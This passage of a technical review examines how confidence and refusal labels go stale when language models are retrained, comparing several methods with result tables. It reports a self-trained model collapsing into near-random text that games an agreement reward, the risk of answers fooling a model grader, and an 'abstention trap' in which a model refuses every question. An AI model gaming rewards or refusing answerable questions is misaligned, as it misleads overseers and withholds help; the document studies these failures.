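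Their conclusion relies on AUROC, their main measure. Squared error, which is closer to a Brier score, was lower in all eleven refreshed runs that finished. With only one unrefreshed run for each kind of text, a baseline that did badly by chance could explain this pattern, and the differences in the first format are tiny. Still, stale labels can damage calibration without changing the ranking, so squared error deserves at least as much attention here as AUROC.

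Each refresh was also small, relabeling 100 or 1,000 records from a corpus of 19,840 rows (about 0.5% or 5%). Only one schedule, 1,000 records every 30 steps, could have replaced more than about a fifth of the labels by step 250. With the longer training text, the run on that schedule exceeded its time limit. With labels only, it had the best AUROC and lowest squared error of any run in that format. One run isn't enough to show that larger refreshes work, but the experiment didn't really test a full refresh.

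Refreshing the labels did more harm in reinforcement learning than in supervised training. AUROC peaked at 0.700 without refreshing, and between 0.506 and 0.665 with refreshes every 6, 12 or 23 steps. Relabeling 500 records at a time gave lower peaks than relabeling 100. A lack of drift can't explain the harm, because replacing labels with nearly identical ones should have had almost no effect. The new labels may have been noisier, or the model's behavior may have changed more than in supervised training, but the results don't distinguish between the two.

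### Old labels that still teach the right lesson

A model can sometimes learn to describe its current behavior from labels that describe its past behavior. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to report whether a hint in a question had affected its answer. The labels came from the original model and never changed, and a penalty kept the model's answers close to their original distribution.

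Some answers changed despite the penalty. On held-out questions where the old and new behavior required different explanations, the model's explanation matched its new behavior 79% of the time. The rate was 82% on a task about moral judgments and 63% on one about refusals. Without the penalty, the model's behavior changed more, and its explanations matched the old behavior better than the new.

Guo and colleagues tested how accurate the labels had to be by relabeling the training data at every step and deliberately making some of the new labels wrong. The explanations followed the model's current behavior when at least 70% of the labels were correct, and collapsed when 60% or fewer were. In all of these runs, the model's behavior matched the original model's about half the time, so whether the labels matched its current behavior mattered more than how close it stayed to the original.

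The 70% figure isn't a general threshold. In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen on explanation labels from a Llama model, which agreed with Qwen's own labels on only 53% of examples. Qwen's explanations still followed its own behavior, although their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Random errors may do more damage than the consistent errors of a similar model. A test of different learning rates also suggests that agreement alone doesn't decide the outcome.

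A large update to a model may call for some retraining even where a small one doesn't. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict their own behavior, then changed that behavior with 1,000 further examples. The predictions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o mostly followed the change without new labels, while the results for GPT-3.5 were weak. With more examples, the models lost the ability to predict themselves. Early tests suggested that mixing in self-prediction examples helped preserve this ability.

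These findings may not carry over to confidence. The model's weights contain the information needed to predict its answer, but grading that answer may require information they lack. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be consistent with themselves, makes this distinction and notes that correctness labels require an outside source of truth. A model that has learned a false claim can predict that it will repeat the claim without having any sign that the claim is wrong.

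For small changes, though, old confidence labels may be good enough, as they apparently were on trivia in Xi and colleagues' experiment.

### When the model writes its own answer key

When developers don't have an answer key, some use the model's most common answer as the label. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way with reinforcement learning. They sampled 32 solutions per problem and rewarded those that agreed with the majority answer, which they recomputed from the current model at every step.

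On DAPO, a set of 17,398 mathematics problems, accuracy on separate tests at first rose about as fast as it did when training on true answers. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. By the end, the model wrote near-random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. This earned nearly the maximum reward because all the solutions agreed.

Shafayat and colleagues then computed the majority answers once, with the original model, and trained against those fixed labels. Training was much more stable than with refreshed labels and achieved comparable performance.

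When a model is trained on its own majority-vote answers, it can learn to repeat its mistakes, and recomputing its confidence labels can then make them less accurate. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question four times in ten and the same wrong answer six times. The majority vote selects the wrong answer, and training on it might raise that answer's share to nine in ten. A recomputed confidence label based on agreement would then rise from 60% to 90%, although the model's accuracy had fallen from 40% to 10%.

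Grading against an answer key prevents this feedback, because the correct answer doesn't change with the model. After the same training, the confidence label would fall from 40% to 10%. The model would still get worse, but its new label would reflect the decline.

The mathematics experiment includes a good control for this explanation. Shafayat and colleagues also trained a model by rewarding agreement with the true answers instead of the majority answer. They still sampled fresh solutions from the current model at every step, and accuracy kept improving past the point where the self-trained model had collapsed. The collapse therefore came from letting the model decide which answers counted as correct, not from using fresh samples.

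A small answer key can still provide some protection. The researchers held out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, and found that accuracy on those problems showed when to stop training. A developer who has to label most questions by agreement could also grade a small set, and stop recomputing labels once agreement rises but accuracy doesn't. The key must also be reliable. If another language model grades the answers, training could favor answers that fool the grader.

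### Does the loop settle down?

Even with a perfect answer key, the training that follows each refresh may change the model's answers again. Whether the labels eventually stop changing depends on how strongly they affect the model's accuracy.

Suppose the developer restarts from the same model each round and trains it on the latest labels. For a single question, let ℓ be the label and F(ℓ) the trained model's accuracy on that question. The next label is F(ℓ), so the label stops changing when F(ℓ) = ℓ. If changing the label by some amount always changes accuracy by at most s times that amount, and s is less than 1, each round reduces the label's distance from this stable value to at most s times what it was.

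For example, let F(ℓ) = 0.3 + 0.4ℓ, so s is 0.4. A label that starts at 0.90 moves to 0.66, 0.56, 0.53 and 0.51 over four rounds, approaching 0.50. With ten samples per question, sampling noise would hide the remaining error after two or three rounds.

The labels can fail to settle if accuracy reacts more strongly to them. For example, if a model learned to check its work carefully only on questions with low labels, accuracy might follow F(ℓ) = 1 − ℓ. A label that started at 0.9 would then alternate between 0.1 and 0.9, and recomputing it would never reduce the error. With many questions, the condition for settling applies to the whole set of labels, because the label on one question can affect accuracy on others.

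The little evidence available suggests that accuracy after training depends only weakly on the labels. Average accuracy was almost the same with different confidence numbers in Xi and colleagues' experiment, and with different sets of labels in Cacioli's two Gemma runs. If this holds, recomputing the labels once and retraining from the same starting point should be nearly enough. However, these are averages, and the labels could have a stronger effect on individual questions.

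Research on performative prediction, a term Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, studies similar loops in which predictions change the outcomes they predict. A traffic forecast does this when it sends drivers onto another road. The comparison with label refresh is only an analogy. The theory's best-known convergence guarantee assumes a loss with a single, bowl-shaped minimum, which a large neural network doesn't have.

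Most developers would continue training the current model instead of starting again, since that takes less compute. The side effects of each round can then build up, and the labels may settle only because the model has stopped varying its answers. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, and the developer trains it on one sampled answer until it gives no other. The label then has a 60% chance of moving to 100% and a 40% chance of moving to 0%. Recomputing the label later will give the same result, and in the second case the model no longer gives the correct answer, which it used to give most of the time.

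## Does reinforcement learning on fresh answers solve the problem?

Reinforcement learning can train a model's confidence without stored confidence labels, because it scores each answer as soon as the model gives it. In one experiment, a model's accuracy rose by 22 points during training, and its stated confidence still matched its accuracy at the end. But nobody has tested whether the fresh scores were the reason. A model trained this way can also end up refusing every question, and it learns slowly about confidence levels it rarely states.

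These experiments measure the accuracy and calibration of finished models. None of them counts stale labels, so we can only infer how much staleness the training prevented.

### Scoring an answer as soon as the model gives it

For this kind of training, a developer stores only questions and their correct answers, which don't change when the model does. At each step, the current model writes several responses to a question, and a program compares each response's answer with the stored answer and computes a reward. The most common method for this training, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely, and discards all the responses.

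If the reward depends only on correctness, a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the model has no reason to admit doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for inaccurate confidence and called the method RLCR. If q is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

z − (q − z)².

At 90% confidence, the reward is 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. At 20% confidence, those rewards are 0.36 and −0.04.

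Let p be the probability that the current model's answer is correct. The expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The squared term is never negative, so the average reward is highest when the model states q = p. The average reward is then p², which rises with p, so it is highest when the model also gives the answer most likely to be correct.

The penalty (q − p)² has the same form as the staleness term in the Brier score, but here p is always the current model's accuracy. Suppose accuracy on a question has risen from 20% to 80% and the model still states 20% confidence. Its expected reward is 0.28, but would be 0.64 if it stated 80%. Training therefore raises the stated confidence without anyone recomputing a label.

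Strictly, p is the chance that a particular answer is right, given the information available to the model, so the best confidence can differ between answers to the same question.

### Confidence that kept up with accuracy

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. They supplied the passages but removed one or both of the relevant ones for two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. In the table, ECE is expected calibration error.

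| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Accuracy on six other tests | ECE on six other tests | AUROC on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, with a separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
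| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

By the end of training, labels computed from the original model would have been about 22 points too low on average, adding at least 0.05 to the Brier score. RLCR's confidence was off by only 0.03. This is good evidence that confidence trained on fresh answers can keep up with a large change in accuracy. But the passages supplied the facts, so the model mostly improved at reading and following the format. The result doesn't show what would happen if the model had learned new facts.

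The classifier had up-to-date labels too, because Damani and colleagues trained it on answers from the finished model. Its Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.22, nearly as good as RLCR's 0.21. So for questions like those in the training set, it may be enough to label the answers after accuracy has stopped changing. However, the classifier is a second model of the same size and must run every time the first one answers.

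On the other six tests, RLCR separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the classifier did. Damani and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: the model reasons about its uncertainty in words before stating a number, it uses the same internal representations for answering and judging, and its confidence has to keep adapting as its accuracy improves. Only the last would be a benefit of avoiding fixed labels, and they did not test the three separately.

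In a second experiment, on mathematics problems, ECE was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with a reward for correctness alone.

### Learning to answer first and to judge afterwards

Rewarding Doubt, a method from Bani-Harouni and colleagues, splits the work into two stages. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the first stage rewards only correctness. The second stops optimizing the reasoning and trains the confidence with a logarithmic score, which is log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, with a limit on extreme values. The expected score is

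p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q).

Its slope with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero when q = p. The best confidence is therefore the same as with RLCR, apart from the limit at the extremes.

The logarithmic score would be risky if it also shaped the answers, because a model could score better by being wrong on purpose. If each right answer also earned 1 point, an answer with an even chance of being right would earn −0.19 points on average, even at the best confidence, 50%. An answer certain to be wrong, stated with 0% confidence, would earn 0 points. Damani and colleagues show that a score with a finite range, such as squared error, can avoid this problem. Rewarding Doubt avoids it by training the answers beforehand.

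Wang and colleagues, not the method's inventors, obtained these results by rerunning both methods with Qwen3-8B, training on mathematics problems. The other tests cover trivia, reading comprehension and general reasoning.

| Training | Accuracy, eight mathematics tests | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, eight other tests | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
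| Correctness only | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.732 | 43.9% | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 65.6% | 0.169 | 0.811 | 43.7% | 0.240 | 0.699 |

RLCR was slightly better calibrated on mathematics, and Rewarding Doubt was better calibrated elsewhere. Neither came close to solving the problem for obscure facts. On PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many little-known subjects, the model answered 21% correctly both before and after RLCR, so labels computed before training would still have been about right on average. Its ECE was nevertheless 0.479 after RLCR and 0.362 after Rewarding Doubt. The model was overconfident because it had learned too little about the limits of its factual knowledge from fresh scores on mathematics.

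A model also stops receiving fresh scores when training ends. If a developer later teaches it new facts, its confidence can drift from its accuracy, as happened to the judgment adapter that Fu and colleagues froze between updates. The developer would then have to repeat the confidence training, but would not need to store new labels first.

### Deciding in each group whether a question is known

RLCR never has to classify a question as known or unknown. Each outcome is noisy, but the noise averages out over many answers. KARL, a method for training models to refuse questions, classifies the question as known or unknown for every group of responses.

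Gao and colleagues sample eight responses per question from the current model. If at least one is correct, the question counts as solvable. Correct answers then get a reward of +1, while wrong answers and refusals get −1. If none is correct, refusals get +1 and wrong answers get −1.

One correct answer in eight is a low threshold, and whether a question meets it depends heavily on chance. If the model gets a question right 20% of the time, there is a 17% chance that it will give no correct answer in eight responses, and the reward will then favor refusal. With four responses, the chance is 41%.

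The group size also determines how confident the model must be for answering to have a higher expected reward than refusing. Suppose the model answers correctly with probability c and attempts the question in all seven other responses. Answering has an expected reward of 2c − 1. A refusal earns +1 only if all seven other responses are wrong, so its expected reward is 2(1 − c)⁷ − 1. Answering is therefore better when c > (1 − c)⁷, which holds when c is above about 20%. This calculation ignores GRPO's rescaling within groups, so it is only a rough guide to what each group size encourages. The results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NaturalQuestions.

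| Responses per group | Accuracy above which answering pays | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32% | 32.2% | 12.0% | 56.8% |
| 8 | 20% | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| 16 | 13% | 41.8% | 16.0% | 42.2% |

Increasing the group size from four responses to eight greatly reduced refusals, as the calculation predicts. Increasing it from eight to sixteen did not reduce them further, so the calculation leaves out something important. (The published figures for groups of four add up to 101%.)

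Refusals also affect how the next questions are classified. If each of the other seven responses has a 50% chance of being a refusal, there are fewer chances to find a correct answer, and the model needs an accuracy above 31%, rather than 20%, for answering to earn more on average than refusing. If all seven are refusals, another refusal is certain to earn +1, so answering can never earn more. Even a label made seconds ago can therefore be wrong, because the model's own refusals helped to produce it.

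### Why KARL trains in two stages

A simpler reward, from a method called TruthRL, gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. Gao and colleagues found that it could make a model refuse everything early in training. This happens because of groups that contain only wrong answers and refusals, which were the most common kind of group that affected refusals. In a group with seven wrong answers and one refusal, the refusal always has an above-average reward. Lowering the reward for refusal from 0 to −0.9 wouldn't help, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which restores the same gap.

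With batches of 64 questions, Llama ended up refusing every question. Every response then earned the same reward, so the model had nothing left to learn from and could not recover. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap".

KARL's first stage avoids the trap by using a simpler reward on half of the questions, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so groups without a correct answer have no effect on those questions. The other half use the KARL reward, so the model still refuses sometimes. In the second stage, all questions use the KARL reward, which turns many of the remaining errors into refusals. The table shows what each part contributes, again for Llama on NaturalQuestions.

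| Training | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| R-Tuning (fixed labels) | 24.8% | 18.4% | 56.8% |
| Correctness reward only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| TruthRL | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL reward throughout | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% |
| KARL's first stage only | 50.6% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| KARL, both stages | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

Without the first stage, KARL refused half of the questions. With both stages, it gave more correct answers and far fewer wrong ones than the original model. Compared with the model trained only with the first stage, it answered about 8 percentage points fewer questions correctly and about 15 points fewer incorrectly, although Gao and colleagues say that the second stage does not sacrifice accuracy. Refusing the same number of extra questions at random would have removed about 14 points of correct answers and only 9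 points of errors, so the model's choice of which questions to refuse was better than random.

The model trained only for correctness answered 56.3% of the questions correctly, nearly 18 points more than the original. Knowledge drift that large would have made many of the original model's "I don't know" labels stale. The gain also suggests that KARL still refused some questions that the model could have learned to answer.

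KARL's estimates can go out of date during training. It judged whether the model could solve each question only once, because the model made a single pass through the 19,200 training questions. A question from the first batch may have counted as unsolvable because the model hadn't yet improved. Later batches can correct the model's general tendency to refuse, but no later reward corrects what the model learned from that question.

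Fresh estimates can also vary too little between questions to teach a model when to refuse. When Gao and colleagues trained only on questions that the original model got right about 90% of the time, nearly every group of answers contained a correct one. The trained model refused 0.5% of test questions and got 51% wrong.

### Rewarding refusals by difficulty

*TIAR* also adjusts its training to the current model. The paper describes "I don't know" labels that researchers fix before training, but only the older methods it uses for comparison rely on them. Its own method starts from TruthRL's rewards and computes the share of attempted answers that were correct:

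p̂ = correct answers ÷ (correct answers + wrong answers).

After GRPO rescales the rewards, the method adds 1 − 2p̂ to the score of each refusal, where p̂ is the fraction of attempts that were right. The adjustment is +1 if every attempt was wrong, 0 if half were right, and −1 if all were right. Adding it to the reward before rescaling would raise the group's average on hard questions and so weaken the credit for rare correct answers. In a test, that version lowered average accuracy from 67.1% to 66.3%.

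Like KARL, the method depends on a small sample. If six of eight responses are refusals, p̂ is estimated from the other two. A model with an accuracy of 50% would get both wrong a quarter of the time, and refusals would then receive the largest possible bonus.

The adjustment had small benefits over TruthRL, improving the abstention score on 17 of 31 datasets and accuracy on 11 of 24. The abstention score, F1, combines the share of refusals that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused. The paper claims the best F1 in five of six categories, but its detailed results cover only one dataset per category. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has the highest F1 on only one of those datasets and ties for the highest on another. All the results come from a single training run.

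Fixed labels did about as well as the new method in these tests. With Qwen3-8B, R-Tuning, which uses fixed labels, scored higher than the new method on three of the six datasets, lower on two and the same on one. These results are only weak evidence about staleness, however. Nobody could properly answer most of the test questions, because they rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information. A label for such a question stays correct however much the model learns. Training also lasted only 20 steps on 656 questions, so the model's knowledge had little time to change.

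### The missing comparison

Neither project isolates the effect of using fresh labels instead of fixed ones. KARL beat R-Tuning on all three measures in the table above, but the two also differ in training method, since R-Tuning uses supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. Comparing TIAR with TruthRL shows the effect of adjusting rewards for difficulty, but TruthRL has no labels for known and unknown questions, so the comparison can't show whether the difficulty estimates needed to be fresh.

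A clean test would keep KARL's training the same but decide only once, from the original model's answers, which questions count as solvable. If the resulting model refused more questions it could answer than a model trained with ordinary KARL, the stale labels would be the cause. The fixed labels should come from enough samples to keep sampling error small.

### Confidence levels that a model rarely tries

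When Gao and colleagues used only the correctness reward in the first stage, the model stopped refusing. The second stage rewarded refusals, but the model never produced one, so it never received that reward.

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues reported a milder form of this problem for stated confidence. When they sampled responses from Qwen3-8B and two other open models, fewer than 5% stated a confidence below 50%. Reinforcement learning rewards only the numbers a model states, so it has few chances to reward a low one.

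To see how much this matters, they treat the choice of number as a choice from a list. The push that training gives to each option is

probability of stating it × (its expected reward − the average expected reward).

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model chooses between stating 95% and stating 30%. If it states 30% half the time, the push toward 30% is 0.106. If it states 30% one time in a hundred, the push is 0.004, about 25 times weaker, although the advantage of the better number is larger. The formula assumes the model learns about each number separately. In a real network, what it learns on one question can affect other questions, so progress may be faster.

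RLCR had clear limits in these experiments, but it still helped. After RLCR, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39 points lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 10 points lower. About two-thirds of its responses had one of the same three confidence values. Wang and colleagues report that AUROC fell during training with RLCR and two similar methods. Yet on the eight mathematics tests, RLCR's final AUROC was 0.824, up from 0.719 before training. The training curves may look worse than the results on ordinary tests because the training procedure keeps only questions with both right and wrong responses.

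### Fixed labels return as a starting point

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called CalibSFT, a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 responses to each of 36,915 mathematics problems, about 1.8 million in all. For each response, they computed the confidence target described earlier, which is the average of the question's success rate and the response's grade. Since 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1, they balanced the data by selecting 349 responses for each of 100 confidence values. They trained the model's confidence on all of these responses, but its reasoning and answers only on the correct ones, so that it wouldn't learn to repeat its mistakes.

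The targets come from the original model, so they can go stale during the supervised stage and the reinforcement learning that follows. The table shows ECE after reinforcement learning, with and without CalibSFT. CoCA, DCPO and C3RL are three other methods that reward accurate confidence, and GSM8K is one of the eight mathematics tests.

| Reinforcement learning | Eight mathematics tests | GSM8K only | Eight other tests |
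|---|---|---|---|
| None, CalibSFT alone | 0.142 | 0.306 | 0.255 |
| RLCR, without → with CalibSFT | 0.145 → 0.086 | 0.056 → 0.028 | 0.312 → 0.182 |
| Rewarding Doubt, without → with | 0.169 → 0.143 | 0.163 → 0.177 | 0.240 → 0.189 |
| CoCA, without → with | 0.200 → 0.185 | 0.211 → 0.182 | 0.241 → 0.189 |
| DCPO, without → with | 0.122 → 0.104 | 0.092 → 0.075 | 0.324 → 0.173 |
| C3RL, without → with | 0.281 → 0.144 | 0.052 → 0.052 | 0.480 → 0.174 |

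CalibSFT, a supervised stage, improved average calibration with every method and didn't reduce accuracy. But when Damani and colleagues put a short supervised stage before RLCR, using 500 examples with analyses written by another model, calibration improved and accuracy on unfamiliar tests dropped sharply.

### Does the later training correct the old labels?

Reinforcement learning on fresh answers with RLCR seems to solve the problem on mathematics. Average accuracy on the eight tests rose from 59.3% for the original model to 67.2% after CalibSFT and RLCR, so the original labels would have been about 8 points too low by the end. The model would have been underconfident if its confidence had still matched those labels. Instead, most of its remaining calibration error (0.073 of an ECE of 0.086) comes from confidence bands in which it was overconfident.

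The calibration error was larger on GSM8K, but staleness didn't cause it. After CalibSFT alone, the model answered 94.6% of the problems correctly and had an ECE of 0.306, so it was badly underconfident. The original model's accuracy was 94.4%, so drift can't explain the error. Selecting equal numbers of responses for every confidence value may be the cause, because it gives the model many more low-confidence examples than it would otherwise see. RLCR reduced the ECE to 0.028, which shows that fresh rewards can correct a poor starting point.

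Rewarding Doubt left an ECE of 0.177 on the same test after CalibSFT and 0.163 without it, so most of that error must come from Rewarding Doubt itself rather than from the old labels. The CalibSFT labels may also have been stale before the supervised stage began. Wang and colleagues applied CalibSFT to a model they had already trained for correctness, and they don't say whether they sampled new responses from it. If they reused the original responses, the labels described a model about 5 points less accurate on the mathematics tests than the one they were training.

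The correction did not extend to all factual questions. RLCR after CalibSFT lowered ECE on TriviaQA from 0.152 to 0.107, but raised it on PopQA from 0.257 to 0.322 and on WebQuestions from 0.301 to 0.363. Reinforcement learning on fresh answers to mathematics problems can't be relied on to correct a model's confidence about facts, and may make it worse.

To find traces of the old labels, a researcher would need to grade the finished model on the training questions again and check whether its confidence is too low on questions where its accuracy has risen and too high on those where its accuracy has fallen.
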